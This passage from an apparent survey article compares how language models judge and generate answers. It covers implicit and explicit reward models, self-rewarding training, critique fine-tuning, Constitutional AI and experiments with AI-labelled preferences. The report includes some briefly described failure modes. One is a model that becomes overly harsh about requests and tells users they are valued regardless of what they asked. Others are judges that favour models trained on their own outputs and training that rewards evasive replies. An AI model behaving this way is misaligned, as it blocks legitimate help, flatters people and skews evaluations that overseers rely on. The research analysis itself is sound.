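With $\delta = \beta = 1$, the chance that a model that never misjudges a solution will solve a problem rises from one in a billion to less than three in a billion.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every network. They trained Pythia-1B as both kinds of reward model and found that a model can judge answers accurately even when it has almost no chance of writing them. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit one 98.0 per cent. When the implicit model had to write routes itself, it didn't produce a single valid one, even for the networks it had trained on.

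Razin and colleagues think that implicit reward models do worse because they depend too much on particular words. In an explicit model, if training changes only the final layer, a step on one labelled pair changes the reward of another answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\, h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle,$$

where each $h$ is the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer. These representations largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer gains too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. If training makes "yes" more probable at some point in an answer, it takes probability from the other words that could stand there, including "certainly".

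This effect can be extreme. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models, built from four small language models, to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The training data used four fixed wordings of each kind of answer, and both kinds of reward model ranked those wordings perfectly. The explicit models were still perfect on paraphrases, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing, because they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed.

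With ordinary preference data, the difference is smaller and sometimes reverses. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models built on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
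| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, the implicit models led by ten points on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this lead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that implicit models are simply worse judges. They do show that it is risky to use a policy's implicit reward to judge answers in unfamiliar wording.

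Their theorem shows that a good implicit judge can exist, but not how many examples are needed to learn one, so it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. The Hamiltonian experiment does address learning, but only on one artificial task. Razin and colleagues accept that the simplicity of rewards may explain why generators trained with a separate reward model beat those trained with DPO, but they suggest that DPO's dependence on particular words could be another cause. The results on two-word summaries are some evidence against that being the main cause. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that this dependence exists even when answers are a single token long, so it should have hurt DPO on two-word summaries too, yet the separate reward model gave almost no advantage there.

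### Sharpening

A generator can also supply a reward before it has seen any preference data. Huang and colleagues study the case where a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that it already gives that answer,

$$r_{\text{self}}(y|x) = \log\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x).$$

They use the term sharpening for training that moves a model towards the answers its own reward favours. With this reward, the exact solution of the standard objective is

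$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

The same formula describes a judge that likes familiar text, except that here familiarity is the whole reward.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers to a question. Whether or not the first answer is right, training at $\beta = 1$ squares these numbers and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the first answer's probability above 0.99.

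Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the model's most probable answer is right. Consider many questions on which the model has these probabilities. If its most probable answer is right on 60 per cent of them, its second on 30 per cent and its third on 10 per cent, sharpening raises accuracy from 41 per cent to 48 per cent at $\beta = 1$, and towards 60 per cent as $\beta$ shrinks. If the most probable answer is instead right on 20 per cent and the second on 70 per cent, accuracy falls from 33 per cent to 31 per cent at $\beta = 1$, and towards 20 per cent as $\beta$ shrinks.

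With only three possible answers, anyone could pick out the most probable one without training. This is much harder with long answers. Suppose an answer begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most likely token at each step starts with A and so misses the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy. They use this difference to explain the puzzle about information, arguing that the weights already determine which complete answer is most probable and that training makes that answer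 easy to produce.

Training can find the favourite only if it turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)|x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer. $C$ is the average number of attempts the model needs before it writes that answer. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples that training needs grows at least roughly in proportion to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer.

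Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all of this assumes a model's most probable answer is worth finding. To test the assumption, they had seven models write 50 answers to each question in six tasks and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step. On the MATH competition problems, Phi-3.5-Mini gave its correct solutions noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

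### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

In self-rewarding training, the judge changes every round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the reward in round $t$ is the current model's log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y|x)$. In each round, the model generates $n$ pairs of answers and trains on the differences between their rewards, with its current weights as the reference. If every round were solved exactly, with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the most likely answer in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds.

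Real training is not exact, because it uses a limited number of samples. Fu and colleagues describe a model's readiness for self-rewarding with the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right],$$

which is the coverage coefficient of the current model. A model that is certain of its favourite answer to every question has a condition number of 1. One that spreads its probability almost evenly over $M$ answers has a condition number of about $M$. Long answers make the number very large. If the favourite answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the condition number is about 38,000.

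For a single round, Fu and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound on the failure rate of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. Failure means that the trained model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. Above one half, choosing the likeliest token at each step always finds the favourite. Below it, that method can fail. When $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, one round can't be relied on, however cleverly the algorithm uses the samples.

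Read literally, this bound has a loophole. A procedure that always produced one fixed answer would never fail, because the resulting model would put all its probability on its own most likely answer. Huang and colleagues' version avoids this by requiring the resulting model to put high probability on the starting model's most likely answer, and it gives essentially the same rate.

For $T$ rounds, Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than a constant times

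$$\frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The second term of $B_T$ depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding works because repetition lets a model overcome a poor start.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy for each round. The regularisation parameter $\beta$ must be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.01 for 10,000 samples. On every question and in every round, the log-probability of the most likely answer must exceed that of the second most likely by at least the constant $\gamma$. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any question in any round, and it must not be close to zero.

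The definition of $c$ weakens the conclusion considerably. It covers every round from the start, so $1/c$ is at least as large as $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x)|x)$ for every question. $\kappa_0$ is the average of those values, so it can't exceed $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the lasting term, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If $c$ is 0.01, for example, $B_T$ is at most 20 after one round and never falls below 10. The lasting term also still depends on the starting model, through $c$. Actual training might improve by much more than this, but the bound doesn't establish it.

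The theorem guarantees confidence, which Fu and colleagues call internal consistency, and does not refer to people or to correct answers. A model that answered every question with only "yes" would have a condition number of 1, the best possible value. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference, and they describe the later rounds as efficient learning. But the theorem also measures the later rounds by the model's confidence in its own favourite answer.

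### From internal consistency to human preference

To connect a self-reward with human preference, let $q(x,y)$ be how much people value an answer. If training follows a reward $r$ only slightly, which corresponds to a large $\beta$, the average value of the answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[q]\;\Big|_{1/\beta=0} = \mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}(q,r).$$

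The answers improve if this covariance, averaged over prompts, is positive. The missing premise is therefore that, among a model's answers to the same prompt, people tend to prefer the ones it scores higher. This on-policy agreement is self-reward fidelity. It has to persist throughout training, because each round changes the answers. Even a positive covariance isn't enough when training follows the reward very strongly, because the model then gives only its top-scoring answer, which may be bad.

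Analyzing the model's probabilities alone cannot establish the premise that the model's judgments match people's preferences. Two groups of people with opposite tastes could start from the same weights and run the same self-rewarding procedure, and they would get the same trained model, which would please at most one of them. If the model's judgments do match people's preferences, the match comes from its pretraining text and earlier human labels.

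The premise is more plausible for mathematics than for poetry. Right answers to a mathematical problem agree, while wrong ones often differ from one another. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The most probable poem, however, is the most predictable one, which may not be what readers want. Raw log-probability also favours short answers, because adding a token nearly always lowers an answer's probability and never raises it.

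Most self-rewarding methods use the model's verdict on quality as the reward, not its log-probabilities. A verdict might agree better with people's judgments, since it is at least about quality. The covariance formula applies to verdicts too, but Fu and colleagues' guarantees don't, because their proof requires the reward to be the log-probability.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Checking whether a model's scores agree with people's preferences takes human labels, and developers would like a judge to replace most of them. The judge can grade many answers while people grade a small sample, which is then used to correct the judge's average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such corrections can save at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

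A judge whose verdicts are 90 per cent correct can be useless for measuring the accuracy of a model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, because it could reach that figure by approving every answer. If the judge's labels are free and $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, the best correction cuts the number of human labels needed to $1-\rho^2$ times the original. In this example, if the judge wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, so 1,000 human labels become about 800. In the most favourable case, where all its errors are wrong rejections, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and developers still need about 560. In their own tests, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theoretical limit.

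A judge less accurate than the generator can still help train it, but using the judge to measure the generator's accuracy reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. In self-rewarding training, the same model is both judge and generator, so this limit applies unless the model judges its answers more accurately than it writes them.

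## Experiments that train one role and test the other

To rule out general ability as the reason why better writers are often better judges, researchers can take one model, train it in one role and test it in the other. If training a model to judge improves its answers, neither its size nor its pretraining data can be the reason, because neither has changed. With $G$ for the quality of the answers, the effect is

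$$T_{J\to G} = G(\text{trained to judge}) - G(\text{control}).$$

The control matters because both roles use the same weights, so almost any training will change both somewhat. The data used to train judging may also contain solutions or teach the model to reason before it answers, and either could improve its answers without any transfer of judging skill.

### Learning to criticise solutions

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, started from 50,000 questions in WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites and about two thirds mathematical. Many of its answers are wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and three base models learned to write the critique when shown the question and the answer. As controls, the same models learned to write WebInstruct's original answers, answers that GPT-4o had checked, or GPT-4o's own answers. At test time no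 model criticised anything. Each just solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Before training | Original answers | Checked answers | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

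For Qwen2.5-Math, the effect is 19.3 points compared with the untrained model and 6.7 points compared with the model trained on GPT-4o's answers. The smaller figure is more informative because base models often lose marks for putting answers in the wrong format, as Song and colleagues found, and training on any well-formatted text might fix that.

Training on critiques helped more than training on GPT-4o's own answers, although the answers contain at least as much worked mathematics. The difference therefore can't be explained just by the models learning to solve problems from corrections, which a critique of a wrong solution usually has to include. Length doesn't explain it either, since models trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers still scored 55.2. Models trained on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini scored 52.0, slightly more than those trained on GPT-4o's answers.

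This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of training on critiques, because imitation sometimes didn't help or made models worse. Qwen2.5 scored slightly below its starting point after training on GPT-4o's answers, so part of the 11.8-point lead for critiques may reflect problems with imitation. Each critique example also includes a second worked attempt, the answer under review, which the model reads but isn't trained to write.

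Practice at criticism made the model better at solving problems but did not make its criticism of its own answers reliable enough to use. When Wang, Yue and Chen had the model criticise and revise its own work, it missed real errors, flagged correct solutions, and did consistently worse than when it answered directly.

Evidence from outside mathematics is limited. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, the critique-trained Qwen2.5-Math scored 6.49 out of 10, and the version trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 5.38. A GPT model usually grades this benchmark, so preference leakage is possible. But both models learned from GPT-4o, so leakage could explain the gap only if it raised the critique-trained model's score more.

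### Learning from verdicts alone

Training on verdicts without explanations would show whether the corrections in the critiques are essential. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about images in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*. They took about 40,000 pairs of answers, in which a person or a GPT model had labeled the better answer, and discarded the accompanying written explanations. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, to write its own reasoning and then a verdict. Nine tenths of the reward was for matching the label, and the rest was for using the right format.

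Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether the gain was only in format by repeating the training and rewarding only format. The table also includes ThinkLite, a model made by training the same Qwen model differently, on 70,000 questions with known answers.

| Tests | Reasoning prompt, no training | Format reward only | Trained to judge | Trained to answer (ThinkLite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
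| Reasoning about images | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Charts | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| Video | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Judging | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 57.2 |

The average score on the 22 tests of answering rises from 53.7 to 54.0 with the format reward alone and to 56.4 with training to judge, so format accounts for little of the gain. (The published headline gain of 5.7 per cent is relative and includes two tests of judging.) The model had no explanations to copy, and it learned about as much from verdicts as ThinkLite did from questions with answers.

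The format control received much less effective training than the model trained on preferences. Once the model always uses the right format, every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward and the model stops learning, whereas the preference reward keeps varying. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of judging from the benefit of any prolonged practice in reasoning about images. A run with shuffled preference labels would help, because its rewards would keep varying without indicating which answer was better.

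Wang, Li and colleagues also cite as evidence that judging and answering improved together for about 200 steps of training, but any two skills that improve with training would show this. The two later diverged. Answering peaked around step 350 and then declined, while judging fluctuated.

Imitating critiques helped a great deal in mathematics, but it helped little in a second comparison, in which Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to imitate GPT's explanations of the same 40,000 verdicts. The model's judging hardly improved (from 61.3 to 62.0), and its average on the answering tests fell by less than a point. One possible reason is that a critique of a mathematical solution contains mathematics, while an explanation of why one image description is better contains little that would help with a chart or a geometry problem. If so, the corrections explain part of the gain from critique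 fine-tuning, though not all of it.

The judge-trained model was also better than the untrained Qwen model at judging the judge-trained model's own answers. With one attempt per question, it averaged 54.9 across five benchmarks. When it wrote 128 attempts and the untrained model chose among them in a knockout tournament, the average rose to 59.4. It rose to 64.0 when the judge-trained model chose instead. Training to judge thus roughly doubled the generation-verification gap, the gain from choosing among attempts, from 4.5 points to 9.1. The judge-trained model still often missed a correct answer, since at least one of the 128 attempts was right 94 per cent of the time.

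### Learning to answer and testing judgment

Transfer from generating to judging is less reliable. ThinkLite's training improved its answers but lowered its judging score from 62.0 to 57.2. Three other reasoning models trained from the same Qwen model scored 59.8, 53.9 and 32.3 as judges. Guessing between two answers would score about 50, so the model that scored 32.3 probably often failed to give a usable verdict.

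Forgetting how to follow the judging instructions might also explain the other losses, but training ThinkLite to judge afterwards suggests it isn't the whole explanation. With the same 40,000 pairs, ThinkLite's judging score rose to 64.9, while the original Qwen model reached 68.1. Training in the opposite order was worse for judging. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained the judge on questions with answers, its judging score fell from 68.1 to 62.9 and its answering score rose by only 0.1 points.

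*RewardBench 2*, by contrast, reports that skills a model gains in post-training carry over to reward models built on it. The Tülu checkpoints fit this only in part, since only the first stage of post-training made them a better base for a reward model. Perhaps the later stages, like ThinkLite's training, reinforce the model's writing habits but somewhat weaken the abilities it needs as a judge, though this evidence comes from only a handful of models.

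Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, found transfer in both directions by mixing the two kinds of data. Their judges were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that learned to answer "Is the answer correct?" with yes or no, in some versions after written reasoning. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{judging}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solving}},$$

where the second term rewards the model for reproducing correct solutions. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the control, a judge trained on verdicts only. Adding solutions made the judges better at picking right answers on every task, from sorting words to school mathematics, but adding too many made them worse.

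In the reverse comparison, the control was a generator trained only on correct solutions. Adding written checks of solutions to its training made it more likely to produce at least one right answer in several attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to check deepens a model's understanding of how to solve. A simpler explanation may be that their checks contain solutions, so a model trained on them also practises solving. In one example, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12 per cent. The trained judge converts the minutes to hours and calculates the right figure, 20 per cent, before rejecting the solution. The improvement was larger on the word tasks, for which a program wrote faultless checks, than on school mathematics, for which a language model wrote the checks when given a correct solution.

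### Training for agreement

Experiments that train a model to generate and evaluate at the same time are weaker evidence of transfer, because an improvement in either role could come from that role's own training data, but they do test whether making the two roles agree also improves them.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, tried this without any correct labels. Alpaca-30B performed six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style, and then judged its own output. To keep it from scoring well by approving everything, Li and colleagues had it write wrong answers as well as right ones on some tasks, and choose between two options in random order on others. They kept only the cases in which the two roles agreed and fine-tuned the model on both the responses and the judgments.

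Over repeated rounds, consistency rose from 60 per cent to more than 90. Compared with the original model, answers improved by 14 or 16 per cent (the paper gives both figures) and judging accuracy by about 6 per cent. Cases where both roles agree are more likely to be right, so filtering for agreement gives the model better training data than it usually produces. Either role could have improved from its own half of that data alone.

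Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure of agreement, the correlation between the probability a model gives an answer when writing and how strongly it says yes to the same answer when judging. *RankAlign* then trained the judging role to match the writing role. If the model gave "mammal" a higher probability as the ending of "A poodle is a kind of" than it gave "food" as the ending of another sentence, it learned to say yes more confidently to the first claim than to the second.

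For Gemma 2 2B on such categories, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, while judging got slightly worse and writing changed little. On a task of finding substitutes for a word in context, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and judging stayed about as good, but the model almost stopped ranking correct substitutes highly when it had to supply them. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank) fell from 17.9 per cent to almost zero. On trivia, mean reciprocal rank fell from 52.8 per cent to 9.6 per cent, while the correlation over correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57.

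The training loss applied only to the word "yes" in judging prompts, so this damage to writing is a transfer effect. It shows that the two roles share weights, but not that they share a skill. The damage also depended on the model, as Llama 3.2 3B lost little of its ability to answer trivia. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples of both tasks raised Gemma's writing score on trivia to 59.3 per cent, while the correlation stayed at 0.18.

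### One model as player and referee

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on three kinds of data together. On preference data, the model scored several answers and was rewarded for ranking them in the same order as the labels. On reasoning problems, a program checked its answer. On open-ended instructions, it wrote eight answers and used its own scores of them as rewards. The control was the same Qwen model trained by GRPO with a separate reward model, which had learned from the preference data to write out scores in the same way. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers for AlpacaEval.

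| Training data | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| Reasoning and instructions | – | – | 62.4 |
| Preferences and instructions | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| Preferences and reasoning | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| All three, in equal parts | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| Separate generator and reward model | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 |

Lu and colleagues say that the combined model writes better than the control and judges better than the reward model it replaces, but the writing and judging scores come from different models. The model trained on all three kinds of data scored 44.8 for writing. The judging score of 85.2 comes from a model trained without instructions, which writes worse open-ended answers than the base model.

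They also conclude that reasoning skill carries over to judging, because the model trained on preferences and reasoning beat the reward model trained on preferences alone. But the model trained on preferences and instructions, with no reasoning problems, also beat the reward model, by a margin only half a point smaller. The category scores don't fit the explanation either. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the model with reasoning data scored 84.9, below the reward model's 86.8, and most of its overall advantage came from difficult chat comparisons. Training on reasoning and self-scored instructions, without preference data, raised the judging score only five points above the base model's, which suggests that at this model size most of the skill has to come from labelled preferences.

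These results come closest to testing preference in both roles, since the other experiments mostly test answers that are right or wrong. Training on preferences and reasoning raised the model's score on judging preferences by 28 points, but the win rate of its own open-ended answers fell by ten points. The mathematics training may have caused that loss. Testing the separate reward model's writing could settle this, because that model was trained on preferences alone and can still generate text, but Lu and colleagues tested it only as a judge.

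## AI feedback in place of human feedback: experiments and developers' reports

In Lu and colleagues' runs, most of the model's skill at judging seemed to come from labelled preferences, but a model can also supply those labels. To find out what a developer loses by using AI labels, researchers can have people and a model label the same pairs of answers, train a generator on each set of labels, and ask people which generator writes better. The best-known early experiment with AI labels changed other things besides the labels, so its result is hard to interpret.

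### From written principles to preference labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and next to rewrite the answer without the harm. The model did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad answers, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

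The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticism, but its rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when asked to rewrite an answer without criticizing it first.

The preference labels come from the second stage. The fine-tuned model generated two answers, A and B, to each provoking prompt. Bai and colleagues then gave another model from the same series, usually one that had only been pretrained, the conversation, one principle and the two answers. One such principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They took the model's probabilities for A and B, scaled them to add up to one, and used them as the label.

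A reward model can learn from such a label $p$ by minimising

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a label of 0.7 asks for a lead of 0.85, while a label of 1 asks for a lead without limit. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it usually committed itself to one answer, and its probabilities went to almost 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues moved them back into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which caps the lead that any one pair can ask for at 0.41. Without the cap, the generator learned to give more extreme answers.

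The reward model learned from 182,831 AI labels about harmlessness and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, so people still supplied over two fifths of the preference data.

Crowdworkers then talked with two models at a time and chose between their replies. They judged the model trained on AI labels more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the first model had started from one fine-tuned on the rewritten answers, while the second had started from a plain pretrained model. The workers who produced the human labels had also been told only to choose the more harmless answer, which probably led them to reward evasion. For the final comparison, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer refusals that included an explanation, so evasive replies were now penalised.

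Developers can change an AI labeller's target immediately by rewriting a principle, whereas changing the target for human labels means paying people to compare everything again. This is an advantage, but it doesn't show that a model applies a given standard better than people do. On 438 test comparisons, the language models did slightly worse than reward models trained on human labels, though Bai and colleagues expected larger language models to match them.

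Too much training on the AI labels also made the generator overly harsh about bad requests and led it to tell many users that they were valued and cared for, whatever they had asked. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### The same pairs labelled by people and by a model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came much closer to changing only the labels. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared in three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They then had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities, because labelling models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer for its position. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2 Large's, and used each to train a copy of the same small generator, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.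 People then ranked the generators' answers.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the generator named first. "Start" is the generator before preference training.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against start | 71 | 63 |
| Human labels against start | 73 | 64 |
| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 52 |
| AI labels from Extra-Small against start | 68 | – |
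| Extra-Small's own scores as reward against start | 74 | 66 |

On these two tasks, the source of the labels made no detectable difference. Both kinds of training made answers longer, and raters may prefer longer answers regardless of quality, but both trained generators still beat the starting one after a correction for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful gain after Lee and colleagues made that correction. The finding that the two kinds of label perform alike therefore applies to tasks where preference training improves the generator.

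In harmless dialogue, raters marked 88 per cent of answers harmless from the generator trained on AI labels, compared with 76 per cent for the one trained on human labels and 64 per cent for the starting generator. This is surprising because PaLM 2 Large, which produced the AI labels, agreed with the human choices on only about 72 per cent of the harmlessness pairs, even with the best prompt. If people had been right wherever the two disagreed, training on their labels should have worked better, so the human labels were probably a poor guide on a fair number of pairs. The form of the labels may also have contributed. PaLM's labels were probabilities, while the human ones were plain choices, and Bai and colleagues had found that probabilities worked much better as labels. A fairer test would round PaLM's labels to plain choices too.

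In the fourth row of the table, the labeller, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, was no larger than the generator. On summary pairs where people had been confident of their choice, Extra-Small agreed with them 62.7 per cent of the time and PaLM 2 Large 78.0 per cent. Yet the generators trained on their labels beat the starting generator in 68 and 71 per cent of comparisons respectively, and the difference is not statistically significant. In Gemma's knights-and-knaves training, labels that were often backwards also produced most of the gain. A reward model fitted to thousands of labels can average out errors that have no pattern. However, when Lee and colleagues trained two generators on labels that differed only in accuracy, the more accurate labels produced a significantly better generator. The researchers warn that two generators are too few to settle the matter.

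They also point out that the human annotators of the summaries agreed with one another only 73 to 77 per cent of the time, so 78 per cent looks good for a model. The comparison makes PaLM look somewhat better than it should, because the 78 per cent excludes pairs on which people were unsure.

For the last row of the table, Lee and colleagues trained the generator without a reward model. Extra-Small rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Extra-Small gave each one. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time to those of the generator trained with a reward model fitted to Extra-Small's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Fitting a reward model to the labels may lose information, and the reward model learns from the starting generator's answers, which become less like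 the answers it has to score as training continues.

In helpful dialogue, training started from the same checkpoint that served as the judge. People preferred the trained version to the original 66 per cent of the time. This is unusually direct evidence that a model's judgments can improve that same model, since people compared the two versions and no stronger model took part. However, the judge stayed frozen, so the result covers only a single round of training.

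### Feedback from a stronger model

Lee and colleagues did not include a generator trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's answers. This matters for the summaries because the starting generator had learned from reference summaries in the Reddit data. Raters preferred the summaries of the generator trained on AI labels to those reference summaries 79 per cent of the time. If the reference summaries were that weak, training on better ones might have helped as much as preference training did.

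*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tested this idea on the open models of the time. Developers commonly fine-tuned these models on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained them on preferences from GPT-4. The second step brought large gains, but it was also the first step that used GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues trained several pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, in two ways on the same set of user requests. The usual method first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the requests. For each of the rest, GPT-4 compared one of the model's own answers with one from GPT-3.5, and DPO trained the model on GPT-4's preferences. The alternative trained the model to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the requests, without preference labels. GPT-4 graded the resulting models on AlpacaEval.

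Preference training often raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better with every model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and supplied the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude produced the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from using a critic stronger than the model that wrote the examples.

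The grading may make imitation look better than it is. GPT-4 graded models that had learned to write like GPT-4, and Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage show how much a judge can favour models trained on its outputs. The models in the usual recipe had also learned from GPT-4, but from its choices between responses rather than from its writing. Sharma and colleagues expected preference training to benefit from having GPT-4 as both critic and grader, so the result surprised them. Human grading would have been a better check on both effects.

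One explanation comes from a simulated task with 100 possible answers. The strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality and the weak model's around the 40th. Even when labels are based on true quality, training the weak model on pairs of its own answers makes it perform worse than a model that imitates the strong one, because the pairs contain hardly any good answers.

Another of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation well. They trained Llama 7B on the labelled pairs made for Mistral 7B, which include Mistral's better answers, and Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0 to 47.6 per cent. Mistral trained on Llama's pairs still reached 68.5 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent on its own pairs. If poor answers in the pairs were the main obstacle, Llama should have gained more from the exchange. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that some pretrained models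 respond less to preference training.

These results don't contradict Lee and colleagues, because Sharma and colleagues had no generator trained on human labels. A stronger critic also can't explain a gain when the critic and the generator are the same checkpoint. Sharma and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and Swamy and colleagues later got better results by sampling new answers and scoring them with a reward model. The finding is best read as a warning that when a small model improves after feedback from a large one, the gain can't be credited to the feedback without first testing a control that imitates the large model.

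The finding also shows how AI feedback differs from human feedback. People find it easier to choose between two essays than to write one, and an annotator paid to write hundreds of answers may not write them very well, so asking people to compare answers is a good use of their time. A language model, however, has to read both answers before it can compare them, which can take more computation than writing one. A developer with access to a stronger model may therefore do better by asking it for answers rather than comparisons.

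### Combining the two kinds of label

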